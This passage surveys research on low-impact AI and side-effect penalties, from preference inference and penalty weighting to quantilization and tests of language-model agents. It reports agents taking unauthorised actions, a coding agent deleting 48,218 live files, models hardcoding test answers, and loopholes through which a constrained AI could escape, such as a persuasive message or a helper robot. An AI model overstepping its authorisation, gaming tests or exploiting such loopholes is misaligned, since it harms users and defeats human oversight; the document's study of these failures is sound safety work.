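Here $s_0$ is the state the robot finds, and θ is a list of weights that says how much Alice likes or dislikes each feature of the room, such as a broken vase. The robot considers every path she could have taken to $s_0$ and looks for the weights that best explain $s_0$. It then pursues a combination of these inferred preferences and the reward the designer specified.

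Suppose Alice has crossed the room five times. If she doesn't care about the vase, she has a 50% chance of walking through it on each crossing. If she does care, the chance is 1%. The probability that the vase is still whole is $0.5^5$, or about 0.03, in the first case and $0.99^5$, or about 0.95, in the second. An intact vase is therefore about 30 times as likely if she cares.

Shah and colleagues compared this method with a penalty on any departure from the starting state and with relative reachability. All three kept the robot from breaking a vase in its way. In a room with a moving toy train, the robot penalized for departures broke the train at once to keep it in place. The robot that used inferred preferences left the train alone.

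The method could also recognize a side effect that people wanted. In the task with the battery-powered train, one of the two batteries was gone and the train was still running, so the robot inferred that Alice wanted the train to run. It delivered the other battery even when its specified reward covered only reaching the door. In another task, the robot found two apples in a basket and started harvesting more, although it had no specified reward. Shah and colleagues are not sure that this is desirable, since a robot might do an inferred task instead of the one it was given.

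The method failed when the vase was far from any route Alice would have taken. The vase would then be intact whether or not she cared about it, so the robot could not infer her preference and walked through the vase. Both penalties protected this vase. (The robot also avoided it when it did not know where Alice had started and had to consider every possible starting point, including some from which she would have passed the vase.) The two approaches could therefore complement each other, with a general penalty covering whatever people's past behaviour gives no evidence about.

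Some preferences leave no evidence because people never had to act on them. People need oxygen in the atmosphere, but they did not put it there, so the method would not infer that they want it. Shah and colleagues think this matters little for a household robot but could matter for more capable systems. Similarly, if nobody has ever encountered a new waste product from the chemical plant, the state of the town contains no direct evidence of whether people would mind it.

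The method also requires a model of how the robot's world works and a hand-written list of features. In the vase experiment, one feature was the number of broken vases, so the designers had already thought of vases. In *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past*, Lindner, Shah and colleagues (2021) had the agent learn its features, along with models for reasoning backwards from a state to the actions that led to it. From a single state, their algorithm could reproduce a specific skill in a physics simulator. Learning the features and models makes the approach more practical, but reproducing a skill does not test whether the algorithm would find the side effects that people mind.

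### Asking which changes matter

An agent could also ask what it may change. In *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality*, Zhang, Durfee and Singh divide the features of the environment into those the agent may change, those it must not change, and those it is unsure about. The agent treats the features it is unsure about as forbidden until someone gives it permission to change them.

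Asking about every unknown feature would be tedious, so the agent first works out which ones could affect its plan. In their example, a robot has to turn off a switch as quickly as it safely can. The quickest route would dirty a carpet, and others require the robot to open an inner door and perhaps move a box. It never needs to ask about a third box or an outer door, because its best route would leave both unchanged however its other questions were answered.

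The robot may ask one question about a limited number of features. It chooses the question with the smallest *maximum regret*, which is the most it could lose by not having asked a different question about the same number of features. Suppose it may ask about two features, and the routes have invented scores. The carpet route is worth 10. The door route is worth 8 if the robot moves the first box, 7 if it moves the second and 5 if it moves neither. A long detour that changes nothing is worth 0.

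| Features the robot asks about | What people would allow, in the worst case | Maximum regret |
|---|---|---|
| Carpet and door | Door and first box | 8 − 5 = 3 |
| Carpet and first box | Door and first box | 8 − 0 = 8 |
| Door and first box | Carpet | 10 − 0 = 10 |

The robot should ask about the carpet and the door. If people allow only the door and the first box, it will learn that it may use the door, and it will score 5. A better question would have let it score 8. A badly chosen question makes the robot slower but not less safe, because the robot still changes only what people have allowed.

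Sometimes the agent has no acceptable plan at first. *Querying to Find a Safe Policy under Uncertain Safety Constraints*, a later paper by the same three researchers, describes how the agent can find one by asking as few questions as possible, or prove that none exists. Besides learning from user feedback, *Avoiding Negative Side Effects* (2022) considers changing the environment, which requires less explanation. For instance, if an agent might push a dirty box across a rug, somebody could roll up the rug without telling the agent how much the rug matters.

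Zhang and colleagues assume that the agent has a complete model of its environment. Their main method also assumes that the agent can't infer anything about one feature from the answer about another. People also have to know the right answers. The choice of features matters as much as the answers. If the chemical plant's model has a separate feature for each kind of waste, the agent can ask whether it may release a particular toxin. If the model has only one feature for total mass, the agent can ask whether it may release 2 kg of waste, and people may well agree.

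Lindner and colleagues suggest that the agent ask for feedback when the impact penalty is high. A measure defined without reference to people's values would then determine when the agent consults them. But if that measure were total mass, the agent would be more likely to ask about the 50 kg of oxygen than the 2 kg of poison.

A capable agent might also learn to get favorable answers from people, which would make those answers another proxy for it to game. *Low impact* warns that an agent that plans across several tasks could try to influence its programmers, or look for consequences that they would approve by mistake.

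### Is this less than the full goal?

Krakovna argued in the forum discussion that the important question is whether designing an impact measure is easier than teaching an AI human values in general, and that it is not very important for the measure to be independent of values. Krakovna thought Shah and colleagues' method plausibly passed this test, because it learns what is in effect an impact measure without asking people for anything. In the interview with Filan two years after they published it, Krakovna was no longer certain that such a measure would be easier to learn, but thought people might find a reward function easier to understand if the part that specifies low impact is separate from the rest.

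Turner had earlier given two reasons to keep values out of impact measures, in a list of requirements that Turner no longer endorses. Designers need impact measures most if attempts to teach an AI human values fail, and a measure that depends on those attempts may fail with them. A robust measure of good and bad impact would also be a full solution, because designers could tell an agent to produce as much good impact as possible.

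The second argument applies only to a measure that ranks every outcome correctly. A penalty can work with much less information. To protect the town from the plant, designers need to know which kinds of waste are toxic and roughly how harmful they are. They don't need to know how much production people would give up for a quieter town, or what the town should look like in 50 years. A system with only the information about waste could avoid poisoning the town, though it could not run the town well. Zhang and colleagues' robot needs even less information, only a yes or no for each feature its plan would change.

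So a usable measure seems to need less than the full goal. It needs a description of the world that separates the changes people care about from those they don't, and some indication of which of those changes are bad. It can leave out most of the trade-offs between the things people value. Turner even suggested, with low confidence, that AUP might achieve small good effects with almost no information about values, and that larger effects might need a fixed way of describing the world but still little information about preferences.

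How much work this saves depends on where the agent operates. In a house or an ordinary factory, people already know most of the features that matter, and designers can fill many of the gaps by asking a few questions. When an agent can produce effects that nobody has seen before, it is hard to know which features to include. Designers may then forget some that matter, which is much the same problem that led them to consider an impact penalty.

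## How strong should the penalty be, and can the agent still be useful?

Even a good impact measure fails if its weight, λ, is wrong. The agent still does the damage if λ is too small, and never does its job if λ is too large. Shah's trilemma is also a reason to expect that a safe and objective measure won't leave the agent useful.

### Lowering the weight until something happens

Lindner and colleagues describe λ partly as an exchange rate. If the reward is in tonnes of product and the penalty is in kilograms of waste, λ sets how much product a kilogram of waste cancels. They add that a given λ can have the same effect as a fixed limit on impact, so a designer who finds limits easier to think about can start with a limit. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli suggest a looser reading, in which λ represents how wrong the designer thinks the specified reward might be.

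None of this gives a value of λ for a new task, so designers often find one by trial. They start with a high λ, at which the agent does nothing, and lower it until the agent does what they want. Armstrong and Levinstein consider this unsafe because designers know so little about the right value that they could spend a million steps in the range where the agent does nothing, then jump over the safe range in one step.

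The next table uses invented numbers to show how this could happen. An AI can do nothing, carry out a careful plan or a dangerous one. Each option's score is its task value minus λ times its impact.

| Plan | Task value | Impact | Impact, including publicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Careful plan | 6 | 2 | 14 |
| Dangerous plan | 10 | 10 | 22 |

Without publicity, the AI does nothing when λ is above 3, chooses the careful plan when λ is between 0.5 and 3, and chooses the dangerous plan when λ is below 0.5. The safe range is wide, but a designer who starts at 40 and divides by ten each time will go from 4 to 0.4 and skip it.

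The last column represents what Armstrong and Levinstein see as the central problem. Once the AI has done anything, people may report it and comment on it, which could affect economic policy, philosophy and the whole development of AI. Suppose this adds 12 to the impact of both plans. The AI now does nothing when λ is above about 0.45, and chooses the dangerous plan at every lower value. It never chooses the careful plan, because a λ low enough for the AI to act despite the publicity is also too low for the dangerous plan's extra impact to deter it. Even if the designer lowers λ in very small steps, the AI will go straight from doing nothing to choosing the dangerous plan.

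Designers find out that λ is too low by watching what the AI does. That was harmless in the gridworlds, where researchers could try eight weights and discard the bad ones, but it would be dangerous with a powerful system.

Turner later worked out a condition under which the safe range is wide enough to find. Suppose the task score runs from 0 to 1, every catastrophic plan has at least ten times the impact of any reasonable plan, and the best and worst reasonable plans differ by at least 0.3 in score. Then a catastrophic plan can become best only after λ has fallen to a third of the value at which a reasonable plan first becomes best. A designer who starts with a high enough λ and lowers it in small steps will see reasonable behaviour first. But the guarantee depends on measured impact, so it fails if a loophole makes a catastrophic plan's measured impact too low. Publicity also shrinks the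 gap. In the table, the dangerous plan has five times the impact of the careful one without publicity, but only 1.6 times with it.

Armstrong and Levinstein propose a partial solution to publicity: sealing the AI in a box. People usually propose boxes to stop an AI from affecting the outside world, but this one mainly hides whether the AI is on, so that its mere existence makes no difference. The box stops helping once the AI produces something useful that people notice.

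### When every action looks enormous

Chaos, in which tiny disturbances grow into large ones, can eliminate the safe range in the same way. A robot that crosses a room may eventually change the weather, so the world after any action looks very different from the baseline.

In the vase example, going through the vase earned a specified reward of 6 and changed two objects, while going around it earned 4 and changed one. Suppose the measure now also counts 100 changes in next month's weather whenever the robot moves. The route through the vase then scores 6 − 102λ, and the route around it scores 4 − 101λ. The route around scores higher only if λ is above 2, but the robot stands still whenever λ is above 0.06, so no λ makes it go around.

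Lindner and colleagues expect this to happen whenever the environment is highly sensitive to *typical* actions, such as moving, which an agent needs for many different tasks. Sensitivity to unusual actions, such as firing a weapon, causes less trouble because the agent can do without them. The problem also worsens as the agent's predictions improve. An agent with a crude model doesn't foresee the change in the weather and works normally, but a better physics engine could stop it from acting. Making the agent worse at prediction would be a bad fix, since it needs good predictions to avoid real side effects.

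Describing the world more coarsely removes some irrelevant detail, but even a coarse description includes the weather, which still changes. Lindner and colleagues therefore suggest comparing probabilities instead of individual outcomes, as Armstrong and Levinstein do. If the chance of rain on a given day next month is 30% whether or not the robot moves, the penalty for that day's weather is zero.

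In 2021, Lindner and colleagues knew of no working version of this method. It also averages over possible outcomes, so it doesn't show what would have happened on a particular occasion. The agent needs to know that when a person sometimes knocks over the vase.

### Large benefits from low-impact systems

People can't list every bad effect in advance, but they usually know which good effect they want. Armstrong and Levinstein therefore look for ways to keep the penalty strict while making an exception for that effect.

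The simplest exception is for a message from the AI. Their coarse-graining measure compares the probabilities of a long list of facts with the AI on (X) and off (¬X). The designers add the message *O* to both sides:

$$R = \max_w |P(V_w \mid X, O) - P(V_w \mid \neg X, O)|$$

For this to make sense, the same message must be possible when the AI is off, so another device sends a random message in that case. The penalty then compares a world where the AI sent the message with one where the device produced it by chance. The message has the same effects in both worlds, so it adds nothing to the penalty. If the AI also copies itself onto the internet, that happens only in the world where the AI is on, so the penalty rises.

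Nothing restrains the message itself, which could contain plans for a machine that nobody understands, or persuade its reader to release the AI. Armstrong and Levinstein accept this flaw. Their method confines the risk to the message by blocking the AI's other routes of influence, but the message can still be very dangerous.

They also consider making the exception for an announced success. Suppose people want advice about the stock market. If the AI is off, a person, a chatbot or a random selector gives the advice instead, so receiving advice isn't evidence that the AI is on. This alone would only lead the AI to imitate its stand-in. But people also plan to announce that the advice was good if the advice makes them enough money, and the penalty compares only worlds in which they make this announcement.

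For example, the AI recommends one of a thousand stocks, and the announcement follows if that stock outperforms the rest. A random selector would pick the winner once in a thousand tries. The AI may succeed far more often without raising its penalty, because the penalty compares a world where the AI picked the winner with one where the random selector picked it by chance. Armstrong and Levinstein call the AI a "probability pump" because it makes a good result more likely if that result could have happened anyway.

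This limits what the method can achieve, because a random selector will sometimes pick the best stock but will practically never write down a cure for cancer. If people announced a cure without the AI's help, the most likely explanation might be a mistake or a fraud, and the AI's impact would then be measured against a world containing one. For a related reason, Armstrong and Levinstein want the announcement to have a reasonable chance of happening without the AI, so that the comparison world is not too unusual. They also warn against making the announcement the AI's goal, since it is only loosely connected with what people want, and an AI with that goal might threaten whoever makes the announcement.

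In the remaining method, two AIs each supply one coordinate for aiming a laser at the asteroid, and each AI's objective covers only worlds in which the other is off. Escaping and taking over the world would have a large impact even if the other AI were off, so the penalty still discourages it.

Armstrong later found a loophole in this. The first AI could supply its coordinate by building a robot that gives the right answer if the second AI is off and does something else if it is on. The first AI's objective ignores every world in which the second AI is on, so it doesn't constrain what the robot does there. Since the second AI is actually on, the robot might do anything.

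Armstrong suggested a further condition on the first AI's output. A hypothetical superintelligence studying the output should be unable to tell that it matters whether the second AI is on. A robot that met this condition would probably behave the same way whether the second AI was on or off. Armstrong thought the idea was promising but still flawed. The condition requires estimating what a superintelligence could infer, which may be as hard as measuring impact.

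### Adjusting the weight after each loss

Designers can let λ respond to what happens instead of fixing it in advance. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (William Overman and Mohsen Bayati, May 2026) presents a method for this. At each step, the agent has several possible actions, including a safe fallback called the *baseline action*. As in AUP, the penalty measures how far an action departs from the baseline, but it uses scores from a group of overseers instead of Q-values. The agent chooses the action with the highest task score minus λ times this penalty.

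The agent then observes a loss, ℓ, between 0 for no harm and 1 for the worst harm, and λ changes:

$$\lambda_{t+1} = \lambda_t + \eta(\ell_t - \alpha)$$

Here α is the target, the average loss the designer will accept, and η sets the size of the adjustments. If both are 0.1, a loss of 1 raises λ by 0.09, and a harmless step lowers it by 0.01. Nine harmless steps therefore cancel one harmful step, which keeps harm to about one step in ten.

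Overman and Bayati prove that the average loss up to step *t* is at most

$$\alpha + \frac{(\bar{\lambda} - \lambda_0)/\eta + 1}{t+1}$$

where $\lambda_0$ is the starting weight and $\bar{\lambda}$ is a weight at which the agent always chooses the baseline action. The proof adds up all the changes in λ. The average loss can stay above the target only if λ keeps rising. But once λ reaches $\bar{\lambda}$, the agent takes the baseline action, the loss is 0, and λ stops rising. The total excess harm therefore has a limit, and it matters less and less to the average as the agent takes more steps. With a starting weight of 0, a $\bar{\lambda}$ of 1, and α and η both at 0.1, the bound is 0.21 after 100 steps and 0.111 after 1,000.

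The bound holds even if an adversary chooses the situations the agent faces. But it requires a baseline action that causes no loss in any state, so it does not cover a moving car whose baseline action is to do nothing. The overseers must also be able to tell harmful actions from the baseline action. Suppose a harmful action is worth up to 5 more than the baseline action. If the penalty on harmful actions is at least 2, a λ of 2.5 is enough to prevent them. If the penalty is only 0.1, λ may have to reach 50, and if it is zero, no λ is enough.

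The losses must also be observable. Overman and Bayati show that random errors matter less over time if they average out to zero, and that bounded delays in reporting add only a temporary term. But a consistent error can raise the long-run rate of harm. For example, if nobody notices poison from a chemical plant, every recorded loss is 0 and the rule keeps lowering λ.

The rule also does not create a safe range where there is none. In the example with publicity, λ would fall until the AI chose the dangerous plan, rise after the loss, and then start to fall again. With a target of 0.05, the AI would carry out the dangerous plan about once every 20 steps, and the guarantee would still hold. Overman and Bayati acknowledge that a method for controlling a long-run rate is not well suited to extremely rare catastrophes.

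The test of the method used MACHIAVELLI, a set of text-based adventure games with labels for 13 kinds of ethical violation, such as stealing and betrayal. One language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, scored the available actions for their value in the game. A smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, served as five overseers, which assessed harm, honesty, autonomy, fairness and trust. The baseline action was the one with the fewest violations, and the loss counted any violations beyond that minimum. The next table gives averages over ten 100-step runs, each starting with λ at 0.

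| Setting | *Hero of Kendrickstone*: violations | Reward | *Pendragon Rising*: violations | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always the baseline action | 0% | 35.0 | 0% | 250.0 |
| Target of 5% | 6.2% | 39.5 | 6.1% | 316.2 |
| Target of 10% | 10.9% | 49.0 | 8.2% | 332.2 |
| Target of 15% | 12.7% | 55.5 | 12.0% | 343.3 |
| No penalty | 21.5% | 54.0 | 30.0% | 435.0 |

Violations stayed within three percentage points of every target. In *Hero of Kendrickstone*, the loosest target reduced violations by about two fifths without lowering the reward. In *Pendragon Rising*, every target lowered the agent's reward by at least a fifth.

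In the experiment, separate calls to Sonnet labelled the violations, and these labels determined the baseline action and the loss that the theorem requires. The results therefore show that the rule can keep harm near a target when a judge already recognizes the harm. The experiment didn't test whether the overseers would catch harms that nobody had thought to label.

Overman and Bayati also compared their method with AUP at a fixed λ. In a gridworld with many animals in summer and few in winter, an agent had to reach a goal without harming them. At nearly the same rate of harmful steps, about 22.5%, the adjustable version earned a reward of 70 and the fixed version earned 62. In one winter run, the agent with the fixed penalty waited for up to 33 steps in a row and visited 19 squares, while the adjustable agent visited 36. But the adjustable agent did more harm in that run (55 against 19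 on the experiment's scale) and less in the summer run (61 against 88), so it mainly shifted harm from summer to winter.

### Ranking low impact above the task

Designers can also rank low impact above the task instead of trading the two off. Nayebi's agent has five ranked objectives, with low impact directly above the task. The formula is still a weighted sum, but the weights are far enough apart to act as a ranking. The weight on low impact must be more than 2*B*/*c* times the weight on the task, where *B* is the largest possible size of the task's value and *c* is the smallest penalty above zero. If the task is worth between −1 and 1 and the smallest penalty above zero is 0.01, the ratio must be above 200. No success at the task can then make up for any avoidable impact that the measure detects.

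*Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse, Hammond and colleagues, 2022) ranks objectives more directly. Its algorithms maximize one reward first, then use a second to choose among the policies that do best on the first, and so on down the ranking. The paper proves that these algorithms converge to policies that respect this order.

Either kind of ranking works like a very high λ, so it can make the agent idle again. A robot cannot move a box without changing the box's position. If low impact ranks above the task and standing still has no impact, the robot stands still. Nayebi's proof avoids this problem by assuming that the agent always has a zero-impact option. The proof covers a one-round game in which the agent waits for approval and chooses what to say. The assumption may be reasonable for messages, but it isn't for most physical work.

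Nayebi also covers agents that have learned the five objectives imperfectly. In one round, the probability that the agent acts without approval, lies or has an avoidable impact is at most proportional to its errors in learning and planning. The result for several rounds is much more restrictive, because even in the most favourable case the weights alone are enough only if the discount factor is below a third. A reward three steps away then counts for less than a twenty-seventh of an immediate one. For agents that care more about the future, the proof relies on clipping the rewards (limiting their size).

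The bound on failures also grows exponentially with the number of rounds. With a discount factor of about a third, it is roughly 121 times as large for five rounds as for one, and almost 30,000 times as large for ten. For a long task, the guarantee would therefore be useful only if learning were almost perfect.

### Pursuing the task less hard

Quantilization limits how hard an agent pursues its goal, without measuring impact. *New paper* (2015), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's announcement of Taylor's work on quantilization, describes an agent that has to make money on the stock market and does not care whether it causes a crash. A quantilizer would start from a *base distribution*, such as the trades people normally make, and pick at random from the most profitable fraction, *q*, of them.

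This makes no trade more than 1/*q* times as likely as it was in the base distribution. If *c* is any hidden cost that is never negative, then

$$E_{\text{quantilizer}}[c] \le \frac{1}{q}\,E_{\text{base}}[c]$$

Suppose one normal trade in a million would cause a crash. An agent that picks at random from the best 1% of trades would cause a crash at most once in 10,000 trades, even if the trades that cause crashes are the most profitable. In that case, an agent that always picked the most profitable trade would cause a crash every time. The designer doesn't need to know what the hidden harm is, as long as normal behaviour rarely causes it.

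Quantilizers also don't require inaction to be safe. A self-driving car could use ordinary human driving as its base distribution, which avoids a baseline in which the car does nothing and crashes.

But designers still have to choose *q*, which is much like choosing λ. A smaller *q* makes the agent more effective and the bound weaker. With a *q* of 1/1,000, the agent does roughly as well as the best of a thousand normal attempts. Like the AI that picks stocks, it can make a lucky result much more common, but it is unlikely to find one that normal behaviour would almost never produce. The bound also weakens quickly if the agent chooses each step separately. With a *q* of 0.1, three such steps can make a harmful sequence 1,000 times as likely. And if normal actions have a small chance of causing enormous harm, making that harm 1/*q* times as likely may be unacceptable.

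*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) applies quantilization to agents whose observed reward is wrong in some states. For example, suppose 100 states appear to give a reward of at least 0.9, but five of them really give 0. An agent that picks one of the 100 at random and stays there gets at least 0.855 on average. An agent that goes to the state with the highest observed reward may get nothing. The guarantee is weaker if the agent can't stay in one place, because it may spend most of its time travelling between good states. The guarantee also depends heavily on assumptions such as how common high-reward states are.

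The question of how hard to optimize also arises in *best-of-N sampling*, a common way of using language models. A model writes *N* answers and a reward model picks the one with the highest score, so a larger *N* optimizes that proxy score harder. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) distinguishes four possible results of optimizing harder: the true reward may keep rising, rise and then fall, fall and then rise, or fall from the start. When it rises and then falls, the best setting is just before the fall, and the paper develops hedging methods for finding it. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) instead makes the selection more pessimistic, and proves that this improves on best-of-N in a simplified setting.

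### Would anyone keep the penalty?

A cautious system may lose to a less cautious one. Calculating a penalty takes computing power, and lowering λ slowly takes time. The agent also turns down some profitable plans. In *Pendragon Rising*, the 10% target reduced the reward by almost a quarter. A company that accepts such a loss may lose customers to one that does not. If the systems are powerful enough to cause a catastrophe, one developer who sets λ too low, or removes the penalty, can cause one even if everyone else is careful.

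The loss in performance is sometimes small, though, as it was in *Hero of Kendrickstone* with the loosest target. Under Turner's condition for a wide safe range, designers with a good measure could also find a useful λ without a long search. And companies have their own reasons to prevent some accidents. A warehouse robot that breaks stock costs its owner money, so the owner may want a penalty even without outside pressure. This incentive is much weaker when the harm falls on other people. The owner of a chemical plant may save money by releasing poison, and would probably need a legal reason to keep a penalty that prevents it.

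Low-impact systems might also be useful temporarily, while people develop something better. Naiff and Goel consider the approach promising at least in the medium term, although they see many unsolved problems in defining and achieving low impact. But a temporary measure helps only if competitors also wait. Christiano wrote that low impact would be what people need if they could build an AI that would quickly transform the world, had all decided not to, and were worried about doing it by accident. He thought this situation quite unlikely. If it did arise, people would already have solved the problem of competition by agreeing to hold back, and the penalty would only have to prevent accidents.

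## Do low-impact rules help language-model agents?

Most of today's AI agents are language models connected to tools, such as commands that edit files or send email. Their users usually describe the task in words rather than giving them a formula with a penalty weight, and sometimes add that the agent should leave everything else alone. In tests from 2026, one such instruction stopped all unwanted changes, and announcing a penalty for harm halved the number of harmful changes. But language-model agents also often did more than their users had asked, and training a small model to be careful with familiar tools did not make it careful with new ones.

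### From a formula to an instruction

Language models are trained on human writing, which gives them some information about what people object to. The designers of the chemical plant had to specify that a little poison is worse than a lot of oxygen, but a language model usually doesn't need to be told this. That is why Overman and Bayati could use a small language model to score actions for their calibrated penalty. A language model can also follow an exception stated in one sentence, such as permission to delete anything in a temporary folder.

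An instruction to avoid side effects doesn't specify a baseline, deviation measure or penalty weight. If a user asks an agent to tidy a project folder without side effects, the agent has to decide whether an old log file is part of the mess, whether moving a file is as bad as deleting it, and how much mess to leave for the sake of caution. Its answers depend on what the model has learned, and nobody can look them up, whereas a designer who writes a penalty settles these questions in advance, though sometimes badly.

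### A penalty in training need not become a goal

Developers could instead include an impact penalty in the reward they use to train a model. Most theory on impact penalties assumes the resulting agent chooses whatever scores best on the reward minus the penalty. Turner later argued that trained agents generally don't work this way.

According to Turner's *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), reward is a number that the training algorithm uses to make the actions that led to it more likely in similar situations. This happens whether or not the agent thinks about reward. If a person rewards a robot whenever it puts trash in a can, training strengthens whatever helped it recognise trash, pick it up and carry it to the can. If the robot later finds out that a button produces the reward, it has no particular reason to press the button, because training has only strengthened its habits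 of dealing with trash.

Turner argues that selecting agents that get a lot of reward need not produce agents that pursue reward, because training selects equally for pursuing anything that always accompanies the reward. If an agent earns reward only by reaching a goal, and the goal is always the only red object, training favours agents that go to red objects just as much as agents that seek reward. Evolution similarly selected people for passing on their genes, but people mostly pursue other things.

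Researchers have also proved that certain learning algorithms eventually find the policy with the highest reward. Turner thinks these theorems reveal little about real systems, because their conditions are too demanding. One condition is that the agent tries every possible action at least once, which would soon destroy it.

Any penalty that developers use only in training, even one that measures impact perfectly, may teach an agent habits that prevent damage only in situations like those in training. Suppose a coding agent earns 10 points for finishing a task and loses 5 for each file it deletes outside its own folder. During training, it can delete such files only with one particular command. It might learn to predict which files will disappear and protect those outside its folder, to check the folder name in that command, or never to use the command. All three habits earn the same reward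 in training. But if the agent later writes its own program for deleting files, only the first habit protects files outside its folder.

On this view, the penalty weight affects how strongly training discourages an action, but the trained agent may not weigh impact against its task at all. Turner therefore advises researchers to stop looking for objectives that are safe to maximise and instead study what kind of thinking their training produces.

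The same argument weakens some of the objections to impact penalties. An agent builds a helper to avoid a penalty only if it is looking for ways to reduce the penalty, and an agent that has merely learned careful habits has no reason to do that. Loopholes still matter during training, though. Language models have learned to pass programming tests by writing the expected answers into their code, and a model could likewise stumble on a harmful action that the penalty misses and learn to repeat it.

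It is uncertain how far the argument applies to language models. Turner's essay covers one family of training methods, and Turner had not yet analysed agents that start out as language models. Such a model has already been trained on text about reward, so further training with these methods could strengthen any reasoning that aims at reward. Turner now considers this more likely than in 2022, but still doesn't expect it by default.

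Developers can also avoid the problem by applying the penalty outside the model, as Overman and Bayati do. The penalty then applies even if the model has never adopted low impact as a goal.

### Careful with some tools and careless with others

*Small Agents Should Know What Their Tools Do* (Kovalenko and Redchych, 2026) shows how narrow a learned habit can be in small language models. Kovalenko and Redchych built a simulated office with a calendar, a mailbox and a task list, and labelled each tool by its effects. Some tools only calculate or read, some make changes that people can correct later, and some are *destructive*, meaning they delete data, reach other people or move money. Sending an email counts as destructive because nobody can undo it once the recipients have read it.

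A program then replays the agent's actions and checks that the user confirmed every destructive action beforehand, that the agent did not repeat actions such as creating an event, and that it looked at the current data before changing anything. The agent also fails if it changes anything outside its goal. Kovalenko and Redchych can check this exactly because they generated each task together with its correct result. Nobody can do that for an ordinary request.

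The instructions required the agent to confirm before any irreversible action. The main model, Qwen3-4B, still took 94 destructive actions without confirmation in 498 office tasks, and changed unrelated things in a tenth of the tasks. After training on examples of correct behaviour, it completed over 99% of the tasks and broke none of the rules.

Kovalenko and Redchych then moved the agents to an online shop. The instructions were the same, but none of the 17 tools had appeared in training.

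| Version of the model | Shop tasks completed | Unconfirmed payments, cancellations and refunds in 547 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 74.4% | 7 |
| Trained on correct examples, first data set | 79.0% | 37 |
| Trained on correct examples, cleaned data set | 82.6% | 24 |
| Same, with effect labels visible and some tools renamed | 83.9% | 19 |
| Same as cleaned, plus examples of declining unsuitable tools | 73.9% | 64 |
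| Cleaned, then trained on pairs of good and bad actions | 67.1% | 5 |

Training for caution in the office made the model less cautious in the shop. It seems to have learned to ask before using certain tools rather than before doing something irreversible. In the first versions, the model saw only each tool's name, description and inputs, so it had to infer which actions were destructive. Showing it the labels that marked these actions improved results slightly, but the difference could have been chance.

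The method in the last row, direct preference optimisation, comes closest to a penalty because it trains the model to favour a good action over a bad one. It nearly eliminated the unconfirmed actions, but the model's completion rate on shop tasks was 16.6 percentage points lower than that of a version given the same amount of further training on good examples alone. This resembles the effect of a high λ, although here the caution came from training rather than a calculation at each step.

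Three other small models also took more unconfirmed actions after training on correct examples. This evidence is weaker because the models completed few shop tasks before training, so they had fewer chances to overstep then. Kovalenko and Redchych tested only models with at most about four billion parameters, far smaller than the leading ones, and larger models may generalise better.

### How an agent deleted 48,218 files

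A careful agent can still do great damage if it misunderstands what its action will affect. In September 2026 a developer reported on Reddit that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had deleted 48,218 files from a live project in 103 seconds. TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* covered the post, which has since disappeared. Several outlets repeated the story, but all seem to rely on this developer's account.

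SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* attributes the deletion to *junctions*, which look like folders in Windows but point to files stored elsewhere. The developer had asked the agent to repair software for analysing old stock-options data, and it did most of the work successfully. But when it rebuilt a testing environment that contained junctions, it treated them as ordinary folders and followed them into the live project. According to the French site Developpez.com, in *Un agent IA Claude Code aurait supprimé en seulement 103 secondes*, the agent had written the clean-up program itself.

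The program also damaged the project's Git repository, which stores the earlier versions that developers normally use to recover lost work. Fadilpašić (2026) reported in *'I broke something'* that the agent later apologised.

Almost any impact measure would have registered the loss of 48,218 files afterwards, but an agent has to calculate an impact penalty before it acts. If the agent believed that its program would remove only test files, it would have predicted almost no impact. An instruction not to touch the live project might also have failed, because the agent would have thought it was obeying.

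Precautions that don't depend on the agent's predictions would have been more useful. The developer could have denied the agent permission to change the live files, or required a list of the real locations of all files before any large deletion. The program deleted about 470 files a second, so the developer could hardly have stopped it by hand. Readers on Reddit criticised the developer for having no backup on another machine. With an up-to-date backup, the same mistake would have been a minor problem, so how irreversible an action is depends partly on what people have done beforehand.

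### Doing more than the user asked

The deletion was an accident, but agents also take extra actions deliberately. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, tested how often this happens. In one example, a user asks an agent to suggest which emails to archive or delete. The agent makes its suggestions but also archives several conversations and deletes some promotional messages. The user loses nothing important, but the agent has made a decision the user meant to make.

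The researchers, from Northeastern University, Carnegie Mellon University and the University of North Carolina, collected 44 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond its instructions. They turned each into a simulated task and added variations, for a total of 286 tasks in areas such as office work, travel and finance. For each task, they recorded the user's request, what would count as completing it, and one or more actions that the request did not authorise. The agent could always complete the task without taking the unauthorised actions, but nothing prevented it from taking them.

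The experiment covered four models at two levels of reasoning effort in three *harnesses*, the software that connects a model to its tools, for a total of 24 combinations and 6,864 runs. Another language model judged the results, and its verdicts on unauthorised actions matched a human judge's in 97 of 100 sampled runs.

Agents took at least one of the listed unauthorised actions in 19.2% of runs, ranging from 10.5% for the best combination to 26.6% for the worst. The rate was almost the same in runs where the agent completed its task (19.1%), so completing the task did not show that the agent had followed its instructions. More reasoning barely changed the rate, which was 19.3% with low effort and 19.1% with high effort.

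The researchers built the tasks from known failures, and each one contains some pressure to overstep, so these figures don't mean that an agent oversteps in a fifth of everyday tasks. But the researchers counted only actions they had listed in advance, so they may have missed others. The tasks were also short, with a five-minute limit.

Zhang, Li and colleagues compared 91 pairs of similar tasks to see whether agents were mainly avoiding harm. In each pair, the unauthorised action directly harmed somebody's safety or privacy in one version but not the other. Agents overstepped in 17.9% of runs with the harmful version and 20.8% with the other, a difference that could be due to chance. In another 87 pairs, they overstepped more often under ordinary pressures (23.5%) than when somebody had planted a malicious instruction (17.6%). This may be because developers have trained these models more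 thoroughly to resist attacks than to leave things alone.

An impact penalty would address only some of this behaviour. It could discourage an agent from deleting emails, although the penalty for deleting a few promotional messages would be small. Another agent in the study was supposed to find a sales target in its workspace, but it searched outside the workspace and read a private finance file. Most impact measures would barely penalise this, because reading a file changes almost nothing.

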